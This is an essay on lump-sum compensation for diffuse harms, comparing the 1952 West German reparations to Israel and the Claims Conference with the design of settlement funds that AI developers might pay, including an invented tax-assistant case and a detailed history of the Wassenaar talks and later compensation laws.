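# Collective compensation for diffuse harms: the 1952 Claims Conference settlement and funds paid by AI developers

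## Lump-sum settlement, diffuse harm and proof of loss

An AI developer that harms a great many people might be able to compensate them by paying one negotiated sum to a body that represents them, which would then share out the money. In court, each injured person usually has to bring a claim and prove it, and recovers what the proof supports. In a lump-sum settlement, the parties instead negotiate a fixed total for many people's losses without adding up proved claims. Governments and companies were making such agreements long before AI, over very different kinds of wrongs.

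According to the news agency JTA's report *West Germany Signs 822 Million Dollar Reparations Pacts with Israel Govt*, West Germany agreed in September 1952 to pay 450 million marks, then worth 107 million dollars, to settle claims made by the Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany (the Claims Conference), a body of Jewish organisations. The Claims Conference was to spend the money on victims of Nazi persecution according to their need, without requiring each to prove their losses.

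This section compares the 1952 agreement with payments by AI companies only in how the settlements work: who negotiates, what the payer gets in return, who divides the money and on what evidence. Nazi Germany murdered some six million Jews and robbed those who survived, and nothing that anyone has asked an AI developer to pay for resembles that. The form of a payment also doesn't show how grave the wrong was.

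### What a claimant normally proves

A person who sues for compensation normally has to establish four things:

1. The defendant did something wrong, or sold something defective.
2. That wrong caused harm of the kind in question.
3. This particular person was among those it harmed.
4. The harm cost them a certain amount.

Lawyers group the things a claimant must prove in different ways. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Showing that the claimant was among those harmed is part of proving the damage and the causal link.

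Lawmakers can make these elements easier to prove without dropping any of them. Under the same directive, a court presumes the causal link once it is clear that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

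Brazilian procedure splits proof into two stages. As the jurist Ada Pellegrini Grinover explains in *The Defense of Transindividual Interests*, a public body or an association can sue on behalf of a group without naming its members. If the court finds the defendant liable for the general damage, individual proceedings follow, in which each member must prove a personal loss, its link to the general damage, and its amount. The court sets no total sum to divide among the members. This procedure spares members from each having to prove the same wrong, but they must still prove their individual losses, which is often the hardest part.

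A settlement can go further, because the parties can agree to do without evidence that a court would demand. One example is the litigation over Agent Orange, a defoliant that the United States used in Vietnam to reduce the enemy's jungle cover. Veterans and their families sued seven chemical companies in a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring for everyone in the same position. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' history, *Agent Orange Settlement Fund*, puts the class at an estimated 10 million people. The companies settled in 1984, so no one ever proved that they had done wrong. They denied liability but created a fund of 180 million dollars, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Agent Orange Plan Halves Vets' Payments*.

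Nobody proved that the herbicide Agent Orange had caused the veterans' illnesses either. In *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation*, the judge, Jack Weinstein (1985), acknowledged that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) traditionally requires "a particularized showing of individual causation and injuries", but he set the requirement aside. No substantial scientific evidence tied the herbicide to any specific disease except chloracne, a skin condition, and it was close to impossible to prove that it had caused a given veteran's illness. He therefore thought it unjustified to divide the money among people with particular diseases. Equal shares would have been simple but too small to help anyone, because about 245,000 people had filed claims by then against some 200 million dollars, or roughly 800 dollars each.

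Weinstein did require exposure to the herbicide in Vietnam, together with death or total disability. About 150 million dollars went to a payment programme on those terms, which he likened to an insurance policy covering an estimated 600,000 exposed veterans. Another 45 million went to a foundation for veterans and their families, particularly those with children who had birth defects. Payment was based on need instead of causation, so the programme must have paid for some deaths and disabilities unrelated to the herbicide. If the herbicide did make people ill, those it left less than totally disabled got no payment from the programme.

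### Three kinds of diffuse harm

A diffuse harm is spread over many people, and each loss is small, hard to measure or hard to trace to one cause. The harm from Agent Orange was an example. The three situations covered by the term are less alike than they seem, and a fixed sum serves a different purpose in each.

Small losses to many people are the simplest case. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harm, includes the case of DoorDash, an American food delivery company that paid 2.5 million dollars to resolve a class action over misleading tipping practices. When an app takes a few dollars from each of many transactions, any one person could probably prove all four elements from the company's own records, but hardly anyone would, since a lawyer costs more than the loss. Garth, Cappelletti and Trocker (1985), in *Access to Justice*, describe the class action as giving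 lawyers a reason to organise a case that no single member of the group has enough incentive to bring. Brazilian courts can handle such cases differently. In Grinover's example, the contents of a package weigh slightly less than the weight on the label. The court can base the sum on the whole damage caused, and the money goes into a consumer protection fund instead of to the buyers.

Serious losses are harder to compensate when nobody can show what caused each person's loss. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives out inaccurate health information. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 people with a treatable illness consult the chatbot in a year. Doctors would expect 500 of them to die, but 600 do. A comparison with similar patients who never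 used the chatbot might show that its advice caused about 100 deaths, but not which ones. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, each of the 600 families can show only a one-in-six chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death. A court that requires each family to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death will reject all 600 claims, even though the company caused about 100 of the deaths.

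Even the figure of 100 would be open to dispute. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, explains that epidemiology examines whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. Most such studies are observational, so researchers cannot control who was exposed or how much. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because full information about how companies manage risk is not public. It also notes that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In Tran's example, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, while the American developer's remains unsettled.

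Other losses fall on a community or a public service rather than on any individual. One of Tran's examples is the gradual erosion of the integrity of shared knowledge. AI-generated errors might, for instance, enter the reference works that a whole society consults. No reader could claim compensation for that loss. The European Union's directive would not help, since it covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

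Brazil does have a legal category for such losses. Its consumer code, as Legal 500's *Brazil Class Actions* summarises it, defines diffuse rights as indivisible ones belonging to an indeterminate class of people whom some common circumstance links. To satisfy the right of one member, Grinover writes, is to satisfy everyone's, and to refuse one is to refuse all. The usual remedy is therefore to repair the thing itself. A judge can order a polluting factory to install a filter and, if it does not, have someone else install one at the factory's expense. Where repair takes the form of money, the money has to go to a purpose, because there is no list of owners to pay. (Brazilian lawyers keep the word "diffuse" for rights of this sort. The buyers of an underweight package have, in their terms, "homogeneous individual rights": separate rights with a common origin.)

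Real cases will not always fit just one of the three. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) found that unequal access was the diffuse harm mentioned most often in the AI governance documents it analysed, with concern for rural communities, students, older people, low-income residents and small businesses. Unequal access seems to be a loss to communities, but it can also be an individual loss, as when a pensioner loses a benefit because a system handled the application badly. The study found no instrument in force that gave the affected person an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have an AI-related error corrected. People who do not know that an AI system dealt with their case can hardly show that it harmed them.

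### The terms of a settlement, in one invented case

Suppose a firm sells an AI assistant that fills in tax returns. The assistant applies a rule incorrectly, and 40,000 users miss a refund. Most of them lose between 10 and 200 euros, but nobody can determine the exact amounts without redoing every return.

A consumer association takes up the matter as the representative body, meaning the organisation, government or court-appointed group that negotiates or receives money on behalf of victims. In an American class action, a lawyer with a single client would in practice play much the same role, while continental Europe has tended to rely on established private organisations, a contrast Garth and colleagues described in 1985. After some months, the association and the firm agree on a lump sum of 3 million euros, which the firm owes whether the true losses are 2 million or 5 million. A Bundestag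 paper on the 1952 treaties uses the German term for a lump sum, *Globalzahlung*, for the Claims Conference's money. If the two sides had failed to agree and a court had set a total for the whole group without first working out each member's loss, that total would have been aggregate damages.

In return for its money, the firm gets a release, a promise by the claimants to bring no further claims over the same matter. It will want the release to cover as many users as possible. One user, a landlord with a complicated return, lost 9,000 euros, and her share of the 3 million is unlikely to come near that. She uses her right to opt out of the settlement and sues alone. She may win the full 9,000, but she has to prove all four elements herself and may lose. In the Agent Orange litigation, Weinstein dismissed the actions of 281 veterans who had opted out of the class.

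Next the association needs an allocation plan, the rules that divide a fixed total among claimants or purposes. It chooses a flat-rate payment, which is the same sum for everyone in a category, whatever each person lost. Any user who can show that they filed through the assistant that spring will receive 60 euros. Users need only this simple proof that they were affected and don't have to prove how much they lost. If all 40,000 users claim, the payments take 2.4 million euros, and the remaining 600,000 can pay for a free tax advice clinic. If only 10,000 claim, a further 1.8 million is left over, and the plan has to specify whether it goes to larger payments, a larger clinic or a refund to the firm. Some users will have died in the meantime, a few of them without heirs. Nobody sues on an heirless claim, so a total built from separate lawsuits leaves it out, but a negotiated sum can take it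 into account.

The count could also be too low. If 60,000 people turned out to be eligible, the association could pay them 50 euros each but would have nothing left for the clinic. Once the total is fixed, the victims carry that risk rather than the payer. Veterans had a similar experience in 1985, when the Los Angeles Times reported that payments under Weinstein's final plan would be about half of what people had expected.

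How much say the 40,000 users have depends on the association. *What Comes After Harm?* counted 53 cases in which AI corporations provided compensation, some after legal proceedings and some voluntarily. It found that the affected communities often had little influence over whether compensation was provided, how it was structured or who received it.

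## The 1952 agreement: how the sum was set and what it covered

Jewish organisations were discussing a collective payment from Germany years before West Germany existed. According to Tovy (2023), in *Israel and the Question of Reparations from Germany*, the discussion began with how to recover stolen property or its value. From the spring of 1943, as reports of the scale of the murders accumulated, two further claims took shape. One was for indemnities to individuals who had lost their health, liberty, livelihood or close family. The other was for a payment to a representative body, for the crime against the Jewish people as a whole.

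In an essay for Frohn's *Holocaust and Shilumim* (1991), the historian Constantin Goschler describes two smaller arrangements that came before the 1952 agreement. After a conference in Paris in late 1945, the Allies set aside a modest share of German reparations for victims who could not return to their home countries, most of them Jewish. They gave the money to Jewish welfare organisations because they thought so small a sum would do more good there than if it were divided among individuals. In the American occupation zone, a Jewish successor organisation pursued claims to property whose owners had died without heirs. In 1950 two Jewish leaders proposed trading those claims to the regional governments for a lump sum, and the organisation eventually received about 50 million marks. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, pushed hard for the deal because he wanted the restitution programme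 finished. In both cases officials liked the lump sum for its economy or its speed, and they seem to have cared much less whether it matched the losses.

### How the parties came to negotiate

Israel, founded in 1948, was taking in refugees faster than it could house or employ them, and by 1950 its finance officials saw Germany as the only remaining source of help. On 12 March 1951 the Israeli government sent a note to the four powers that had occupied Germany, demanding 1.5 billion dollars. The Soviet Union never replied. The United States, Britain and France answered that they could not impose new reparations on Germany, so Israel would have to approach the West German government directly.

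The Israelis wanted a public acknowledgement first. German and Israeli representatives spent months on its wording, with American Jewish organisations and McCloy's office taking part. On 27 September 1951 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, that "unspeakable crimes" in the name of the German people obliged it to make moral and material amends. He named two kinds of loss: the harm to individual Jews, and Jewish property that no individual was left to claim. Heirless claims were therefore part of the matter from the start. (Adenauer had tried something smaller in November 1949, when he offered Israel ten million marks as a token. Jewish opinion received it badly.)

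In the spring of 1951, Israel agreed with American Jewish organisations that it would claim only for refugees who had settled within its borders. The organisations had at first disliked the Israeli claim, fearing it would endanger the existing restitution programme. Nahum Goldmann, president of the Jewish Agency, drew them and others into a coalition, and in October 1951 delegates of 20 organisations from nine countries met in New York and founded the Claims Conference. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *International Jewish Conference Clarifies Stand on Germany* reported that the delegates unanimously backed Israel's claim and also demanded satisfaction of all other Jewish claims, including those of individuals and successor organisations. Bonn would thus face two representative bodies, Israel for the refugees within its borders and the Claims Conference for the remaining claims.

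Goldmann met Chancellor Adenauer in London on 6 December 1951. Without consulting his cabinet, Adenauer gave Goldmann a letter accepting the Israeli note as the basis for negotiations. Goschler concludes from later events that Adenauer had not fully grasped what this would cost.

### The objection to taking the money

Many Israelis thought it wrong to negotiate with Germany at all. In January 1952 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, debated whether to accept the offer of talks. Menachem Begin, leader of the Herut party and later prime minister, called it "the abomination of abominations" (quoted in De Vita, *Negotiating Reparations in Wassenaar*) and said that Israel would be taking "blood money" from the perpetrators. According to Gardner Feldman, in *The September 1952 Reparations Agreement between West Germany and Israel*, the religious parties, the General Zionists and two parties of the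 left also opposed the plan, and the army had to put down a riot outside the building. The Knesset approved negotiations by 60 votes to 51. Tovy ranks the dispute among the fiercest in the country's history.

It divided Jews elsewhere as well. Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor who negotiated for the Claims Conference, told De Vita at age 101 that the critics of 1952 had asked how he could sit down with the people who had killed their families and talk about compensation.

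Opponents argued that decent people do not bargain with murderers, and that accepting money would settle the moral account and let Germany consider itself forgiven. Supporters answered the first argument with a verse from the Book of Kings that the Israeli government had quoted in its note: "Hast thou killed and also taken possession?" If Israel refused to deal with Germany, Germans would keep what they had stolen, and the survivors would go without.

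From mid-1951 Israelis chose to call the payment *shilumim*, a term from Isaiah that Frohn translates as recompense. It implied neither that the payer had expiated any guilt nor that the recipient forgave it. The German word, *Wiedergutmachung*, means making good again, which Frohn finds helplessly naive in this setting. The treaty's preamble likewise refers only to the material consequences of the crimes, and nothing in its terms offers pardon.

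That meant Israel had not formally granted forgiveness. But the opponents were right that it could not control what Bonn would gain politically. Gardner Feldman reads Adenauer's memoirs as showing both a real moral motive and a calculation that Germany would not return to the "family of nations" until it had dealt with its past. Paying did help it return. But denying Germany that benefit would have meant survivors in need going without the money, and a majority of the Knesset would not ask that of them. A survivor who thought the money tainted could not easily stay out of the agreement, because a state and a coalition of organisations were making it on everyone's behalf.

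### The talks at Wassenaar and the crisis in May

The delegations met on 21 March 1952 in a villa at Wassenaar, outside The Hague. The Israelis refused to speak German, although most had grown up with it. On the second day Otto Küster, one of the German negotiators, passed a note to Felix Shinnar, the deputy head of the Israeli delegation, asking whether Shinnar's English had a Swabian accent. The two men turned out to have gone to the same school in Stuttgart.

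Israel asked West Germany for one billion dollars, and the Claims Conference asked for 500 million and improvements to German compensation law. The Germans did not intend to name a figure until they knew what they would owe from another conference, in London, on Germany's pre-war and post-war commercial debts. Goldmann argued that Jewish claims should come before commercial ones. Israel insisted on a definite offer, and in April the talks broke off.

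Hermann Josef Abs, the banker who led the German delegation in London, then won Adenauer's approval for an offer of 100 million marks, about 24 million dollars, against a claim for a billion dollars. Shinnar and a colleague rejected it, and Küster and Franz Böhm, who led the German side at Wassenaar, resigned in protest. With the talks near collapse, Adenauer within days took up Böhm's plan to provide Israel with goods worth three billion marks over eight to twelve years. On 25 May the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told Adenauer in Bonn that the United States wanted an outcome satisfactory to both sides. The leaders settled the matter on 10 June, and the delegations returned to Wassenaar two weeks later.

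The United States played a limited part in setting the sum. Acheson wanted an agreement, but he instructed McCloy in April that the United States should not try to tell the Germans how much to offer. He also advised President Truman against a public statement of support that Truman was considering, because the Germans might take it as a promise to help them pay. Goldmann was content with the American position. After the signing, he asked Henry Byroade, who ran German affairs at the State Department, what sum he would have proposed. Byroade said 200 or 250 million dollars, less than a third of the total in the two agreements. Goldmann told this story almost twenty years later, but it fits the American documents that Goschler cites.

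Opposition within West Germany was strong. The finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, told the cabinet that there was no money. His objection had some basis, since 200 million marks a year was about one per cent of the federal budget. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, replied in effect that the economy would grow and that a more generous acknowledgement of the debt would make Germany more creditworthy. Adenauer told the cabinet in June that failure would put the country in grave political and economic danger. He also invoked the "great economic importance of the Jews", an old prejudice about Jewish power that in this case helped the claimants. Goschler leaves open whether the ministers were influenced more by America's real power or by the power they imagined Jews around the world to have.

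The agreement also lacked broad public support. In a 1952 survey, 44 per cent of Germans thought it unnecessary, only 11 per cent supported it without reservation, and a further 24 per cent would have supported it for a smaller sum. In its edition of the *Communiqué Regarding Restitution for Israel and the Jews* (1952), German History in Documents and Images describes "massive opposition" in the cabinet, the governing parties and the public. Arab governments threatened a boycott, and Syria and Lebanon demanded a share of the money for Arab refugees from Palestine.

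Adenauer, Goldmann and the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Sharett, signed the agreement in Luxembourg on 10 September 1952. The ceremony took ten minutes, and according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency the two sides did not speak to each other. The Bundestag ratified the treaty with Israel in March 1953 by 239 votes to 35, with 86 abstentions. Adenauer needed the votes of the opposition Social Democrats to pass it.

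Timing helped the claimants as well. The debt conference produced a treaty, signed on 27 February 1953 and reprinted in the UK Government's *Agreement on German External Debts* (1959). Gardner Feldman explains that it postponed other countries' reparation claims until a peace treaty with Germany, but not Israel's, because Israel had negotiated first. Greece and Poland were still pressing their claims in 2019.

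### Israel's sum: the cost of resettling refugees

When the government asked the Bundestag to approve the treaty, it explained in detail how it had arrived at each figure. The explanation, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über das Abkommen vom 10. September 1952* (1953), was written to support ratification and may well make the bargaining look tidier than it was.

Israel put the cost of settling 500,000 refugees at 3,000 dollars each, or 1.5 billion dollars in total. It asked West Germany for one billion dollars and East Germany for the rest, which East Germany never paid.

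The West German government first checked the number of refugees. The Israeli delegation produced official records showing that about 540,000 Jewish refugees had arrived between 1933 and the end of 1951 from Germany and countries its troops had occupied. Some 337,700 of them had come after May 1948, at least three years after the defeat of the Nazis. This raised the question of whether Nazi persecution had driven them to Israel, or whether they had come out of Zionist conviction or to escape the new communist governments of eastern Europe.

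The Israeli delegation made a single argument for all 337,700 refugees. German forces had removed almost every Jew in those territories from their home. Survivors who went back found their families gone, their property in other people's hands, the economy in ruins and the local population hostile. The delegation argued that neither Zionism nor communism would have caused so many people to flee without what the Nazis had done first. Some of the refugees would presumably have emigrated anyway, but nobody tried to identify them, and no refugee had to give evidence of why they had left.

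Next came the cost per head. The West German ministry responsible for expellees, which had millions of displaced Germans to settle and so knew something about the subject, made its own estimate from Israeli data and arrived at 2,500 dollars at most. The rest is arithmetic:

- 500,000 refugees at 2,500 dollars each come to 1.25 billion dollars.
- Two-thirds of that is about 833 million dollars.
- At roughly 4.2 marks to the dollar, this makes 3.5 billion marks.

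Bonn then offered three billion marks, citing what its economy could bear, and Israel accepted. The original claim was worth about 4.2 billion marks. The lower cost per head reduced it by 700 million, and Bonn's argument about its limited means reduced it by another 500 million. "We got less than we had hoped for", the Israeli negotiator George Josephthal said in a statement that the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the day before the signing.

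The figure represents what a third party, the Israeli state, had to spend because of the persecution. Neither side ever added up what the refugees had lost, and the state's spending was far easier to estimate than the value of a destroyed community. This basis also suited both governments legally. Israel had not existed during the war and so could not claim reparations in the usual sense, and the German government stressed that Israel was not pressing the claims of injured individuals. The official communiqué, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, accordingly describes the money as a repayment of integration costs.

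The government was just as careful about liability. It acknowledged the crimes but denied that the German people were collectively guilty or that Israel had any claim under international law. It considered the duty to pay a moral one that became legally binding only through the treaty. The chemical companies in the Agent Orange case also paid without conceding liability, but unlike the German government, they did not admit any wrong.

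### The Claims Conference's sum

The Claims Conference had asked for 500 million dollars to settle heirless claims. The government told the Bundestag that this demand seemed justified neither in principle nor in amount. It then gave three reasons why it had nevertheless accepted a moral obligation.

The first reason concerned money that the Nazi state had taken through discriminatory taxes, such as the special levy on Jews and the tax on people who fled the country. The victims could in principle have claimed it back, but the Nazis had murdered many of them together with their heirs. Successor organisations existed to recover heirless property, but not for claims of this type. The second was the systematic plunder of Jews in the occupied east, above all in Poland and Ukraine. Neither individual compensation nor reparations between states could cover those losses. The third was that many survivors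 were still in need.

The first two considerations explain why there was a debt with nobody to collect it, and the third suggests who might properly receive the money instead. None of them yields a number. The government's paper states the moral obligation and then an offer of 450 million marks, with no estimate of the unreclaimed taxes, the plunder in the east or the cost of relieving the survivors' poverty. Bonn added a fund of 50 million, which it would run itself, for people the Nazis had persecuted as Jews although they did not belong to the Jewish faith, bringing the total to 500 million marks. The Conference had asked for 500 million dollars, and a dollar was worth more than four marks.

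Israel therefore received about 71 per cent of what it had asked of West Germany, and the Claims Conference about 21 per cent. One likely reason is that Israel had calculated its claim. Bonn's experts could test the calculation and reduce it, but they then had a figure of their own that was hard to reject. They had no similar calculation for the heirless claims, since most of the people who could have described the losses were dead. Israel may also have benefited from American worries that its government might fall if the talks failed, a fear nobody had about the Conference. The Conference was also bargaining for better compensation laws, which it secured in a separate document, Protocol No. 1, and may have cared about those more.

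### What Protocol No. 2 required

Adenauer and Goldmann signed Protocol No. 2, which covers the 450 million marks. According to its preamble, the money was to go to an organisation instead of the owners because, as a result of the policy of extermination, claimants "are no longer in existence".

The Conference agreed to spend the money on the relief, integration and settlement of Jewish victims of Nazi persecution, according to the urgency of their needs, which the Conference itself would determine. The formula did not refer to what a person had lost, so a former factory owner had no better claim than someone who had owned nothing, if both were now equally poor.

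The West German government particularly wanted need to be the only criterion. The Conference included most but not all of the major Jewish organisations, and the government wanted to ensure that the help survivors got would not depend on their relations with the member organisations. It left the judgement of need to the Conference because that seemed fair and because German officials had no records from which to make it. A further rule reserved the money in principle for victims living outside Israel when the agreement was concluded, since the payment to Israel was already helping those inside. People who moved to Israel afterwards could go on receiving support.

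The Conference had to report to the West German government every year on how it had used the money. By three months before the second-to-last instalment was due, it had to have spent nearly everything it had received by then and reported on that spending, so that the government could still withhold money if something had gone wrong.

Withholding later instalments was the only sanction the government had, and it could not impose it alone. A dispute would go to a three-member arbitration commission. West Germany and Israel would each choose one member and jointly choose the chair. If they could not agree on a chair, the president of the International Court of Justice would appoint one. Because the Conference was an association without legal personality, the two states would be the formal parties, though the Conference could join the proceedings and argue its side. For the same reason, the commission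 could decide who would inherit the Conference's rights and duties if the Conference dissolved.

The payer had fairly light control. It set the purpose and the test of need, received accounts, and could go to a neutral tribunal, but it did not approve individual grants or sit on the body that made them.

### Payment through Israel

The Conference received its money through Israel rather than directly from Germany. West Germany was short of dollars and could not move large sums abroad in any convertible currency, so it paid Israel in marks that could be spent only on German goods and services, with some exceptions, such as oil bought with German-held sterling. Neither cash nor goods would have worked for the Conference, but Israel was going to need imports for years. The three parties therefore agreed to add the Conference's 450 million marks to Israel's three billion. Israel would buy goods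 with the whole 3,450 million and pass on the Conference's share.

The Conference was due 450 million of the 3,450 million marks, so its share of every instalment was 13 per cent. The treaty set two annual instalments of 200 million marks, nine of 310 million and a last one of 260 million, but it allowed West Germany to lower the later ones to 250 million and pay over a longer period.

| Yearly instalment (million marks) | Israel's part | Claims Conference's part |
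|---|---|---|
| 200 | 173.9 | 26.1 |
| 310 | 269.6 | 40.4 |
| 250 | 217.4 | 32.6 |

Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany and Israel Sign $59,500,000 Pact on Reparations Deliveries* (1955) reports that Bonn used the option, setting deliveries for the year from April 1955 at the lower level, to Shinnar's regret. For the Conference this meant about eight million marks less in a year, though the total stayed the same. It also weakened the sanction for misuse. Because Israel was not supposed to suffer for a breach by the Conference, the arbitrators could order money withheld from an ordinary instalment only if that instalment exceeded 250 million marks. At the lower level, Bonn would have to wait until the last instalment to withhold anything.

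Israel had a year to forward the Conference's share of each West German payment, so the Conference was in effect lending to a government that had recently been close to bankruptcy. If Israel failed to forward the money, the Conference bore the loss, because each payment to Israel reduced West Germany's debt to both.

The treaty also provided for financial trouble in West Germany. If the country's finances suffered a deep and lasting setback, it had to negotiate before reducing a payment. If the talks failed, it could reduce the next instalment on its own authority while the arbitrators considered the case, but it would still owe the whole amount and would pay it over a longer period. If it ran short of foreign exchange, it could ask to suspend deliveries of goods it needed to sell elsewhere, but could suspend them only with Israel's agreement or a ruling.

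Israel wanted a clause protecting the value of the payments against inflation. West Germany refused, saying this would cast doubt on its own currency. It agreed instead that the terms could be reopened if circumstances changed so fundamentally that holding Israel to them would be plainly unfair. Ordinary price rises did not qualify, so the recipients bore most of the risk that a fixed number of marks would buy less over the twelve or fourteen years of payments.

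### What each side gave up

The agreement gave West Germany only a narrow release from further claims. In a letter attached to the treaty, Israel accepted that its claim against West Germany for resettlement costs was settled, and promised that the state would make no further claims of its own for losses arising from Nazi persecution. Under the same letter, individuals, including Israeli citizens, kept their rights under existing and future German compensation laws.

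Protocol No. 2 does not release any individual claims. The Conference accepted the 450 million marks in settlement of its own demand. The owners of the heirless claims were dead and could not release them, and living claimants had not authorised a coalition of organisations to give up theirs. In any case, Protocol No. 1 was meant to extend living claimants' claims.

Israel conceded one exception to the rule that individuals lost nothing. Under Protocol No. 1, victims who were stateless or political refugees could claim for imprisonment and for damage to their health, surviving relatives would receive pensions, and those in need could draw on a hardship fund. People who had since acquired a new nationality also qualified. For those who had become Israelis, however, the two governments agreed to limit claims to imprisonment and survivors' pensions, so they could not claim for damage to their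 health as survivors who settled in the United States could. The German government reasoned that its payments to Israel were already improving life for everyone there, and it told the Bundestag that the limit would save a considerable amount of money.

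## After 1952: how the money was spent and how individuals were compensated

The 450 million marks were the smaller part of what the Claims Conference obtained in 1952. In Protocol No. 1, West Germany also promised the Conference a federal law under which victims could claim compensation for their own injuries and losses. By the end of 1964, according to JTA's *Jewish Claims Conference Reports Paying $130,000,000 in Eleven Years*, the federal government and the West German states had paid individuals about 4.13 billion dollars. That was roughly five times the lump sums for Israel and the Conference combined.

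On the day of the signing, JTA's *300,000 Jews to Get Compensation Under Pact, Leavitt Says* reported that Moses Leavitt, who led the Conference's negotiating team, expected some 300,000 victims or their heirs to receive compensation. Frohn puts the total cost of German compensation at 77 billion marks by 1986, far more than anybody had anticipated.

The costs could grow like this because West Germany's laws set no limit on the total or on the number of people it would pay (Henry 2002, *Fifty Years of Holocaust Compensation*). If more victims qualified than expected, the German treasury, not the other victims, bore the cost.

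### The promise of a compensation law

Parts of West Germany already had compensation laws, but they varied from state to state. The most comprehensive, from 1949, applied in the American zone, though even there Benjamin Ferencz thought the Bavarian law "rather inferior". West Germany now promised to pass one law for the whole country, at least as favourable as those in the American zone. It had also promised this to the Western Allies in the agreement that was to end the occupation. JTA's *Jewish Congress Issues Analysis on German Compensation Law* traces the first federal law to both commitments, so the Conference was only partly responsible for it.

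Several provisions of Protocol No. 1 dealt with proof. Survivors of camps in occupied Poland seldom had payslips or medical records, and their witnesses were often dead. The protocol therefore required the authorities to make fair allowance for evidence lost through the persecution. Officials also had to investigate the facts on their own initiative. If a victim had disappeared, the law would presume that he or she was dead, so the family did not have to prove the death. The protocol also called for priority for old and needy claimants.

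The protocol also limited Germany's spending by capping the capital payment for a lost livelihood at 25,000 marks, or about 6,000 dollars, no matter how large the business or how promising the career had been.

Because West Germany had acknowledged the wrong, victims no longer had to prove it, which is normally the first of four things a claimant must establish. They still had to show that they had personally been persecuted and how it had harmed them, though they received help when evidence was missing.

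### What the laws paid

The Bundestag passed the first federal compensation law in 1953, replaced it in 1956 with a fuller one backdated to 1953, and amended that law in 1965 in an act whose German title described it as final. Payments could be slow to start. According to JTA's *German Parliament Passes Regulations on Indemnification Payments* (1955), the upper house approved the last of the basic regulations 20 months after the first law. That regulation covered people who had lived in what became West Germany and had lost a job, a career or a business because they were Jewish.

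The laws divided a victim's losses into categories, and one person could claim under several. Victims received a flat 5 marks for each day of imprisonment, or 150 marks a month, a rate the earlier state laws had based on a labourer's earnings. Two years in a concentration camp came to 3,600 marks. Claimants had to prove the dates of their imprisonment but not the losses it had caused, and the rate was the same whatever had happened to them in the camp.

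People whose health had been damaged could receive a monthly pension, which was worth far more over a lifetime. Around 2000, some 100,000 people were still drawing pensions under the laws, at an average of about 1,000 marks a month. Henry judged that no later programme came close to these pensions in value.

Between October 1953 and the end of 1987, victims and their heirs submitted more than 4.3 million claims, and the authorities approved 2.014 million, or about 47 per cent. These are counts of claims, not people, so someone who won compensation for imprisonment but not for a ruined career is counted once among the successes and once among the failures. Nobody knows how many people received nothing.

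Social Democrats in the Bundestag were among those who thought officials too strict. One of them, Adolf Arndt, complained in 1955 that the administration and the courts were not so "narrow-minded, sometimes heartless" in any other field. The law was also new and complicated, and West Germany's highest civil court issued almost 2,000 decisions on it within the law's first decade. The United Restitution Organization, a legal aid society that the Conference helped to finance, brought many of these cases. Henry credits its lawsuits with many of the improvements in compensation. The Conference may therefore have helped some victims win pensions by funding their lawyers, even if it gave those victims nothing directly.

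### Proving the cause of an illness

Claims for damage to health were the hardest to prove. A survivor with heart disease or depression in 1955 had to show that persecution had caused it. German doctors, or doctors approved by the German authorities, examined the claimants. Henry describes these early examinations as traumatic and the doctors as exceptionally rigid about accepting a link to persecution. There is evidence that some victims dropped their claims rather than submit to an examination.

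Protocol No. 1 could do little about the difficulty of proving what caused an illness. When papers are missing, an official can accept a claimant's own account of where she was in 1943, but it cannot establish whether she would have been ill anyway. As with Agent Orange, doctors can seldom prove what made a particular person ill, so a strict examiner can reject nearly every claim without being demonstrably wrong about any of them.

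The 1965 law dealt with part of the problem through a presumption. If a survivor had spent at least a year in a concentration camp and now had a reduced capacity for work, the authorities had to presume that persecution had caused enough of the reduction to qualify the survivor for the minimum pension. Claimants could document a year in a camp. The presumption must have given pensions to some people who would have fallen ill anyway, but that seems far better than making camp survivors argue with doctors over what caused their illnesses. The law came twenty years after the war ended, too late to help survivors who had already died.

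Claims for lost possessions faced a similar obstacle. A separate 1957 law covering bank accounts, securities, furniture and other movable property confiscated by the Nazi authorities required strict proof, and again some victims seem to have given up because they thought it hopeless. Those who succeeded did not receive the full value of what they had lost, because payments were not directly tied to that value. West Germany eventually paid about 3.9 billion marks under this law.

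### Who the laws left out

Compensation depended heavily on where a person had lived before the war and where they went afterwards. Henry gives the example of two lawyers, one German and one Polish, who survive the same concentration camp and emigrate to the United States. Both can claim for their imprisonment. Only the German can also claim a lifelong pension for his damaged career, because West Germany believed it owed more to its former citizens.

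The largest excluded group was victims living in communist countries, who could not claim at all. West Germany argued that it had no diplomatic relations with those states, and it did not want to put hard currency into their economies. Victims who later escaped to the West did not automatically qualify either. Jewish Virtual Library's *Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany* explains that the laws originally covered only certain victims who had reached the West by October 1953. Tens of thousands arrived after that.

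Citizens of western European countries who had gone home after the war had to seek compensation from their own governments. In the 1950s and 1960s, West Germany made agreements with 11 of those governments and paid each a lump sum to distribute among Nazi victims in its country. For these people, too, the lump sum replaced a claim against Germany.

West Germany held that Austria was itself a successor to the Nazi regime and should pay Austrian victims. Austria replied that it had been Hitler's first victim, and for decades it paid them only modest amounts.

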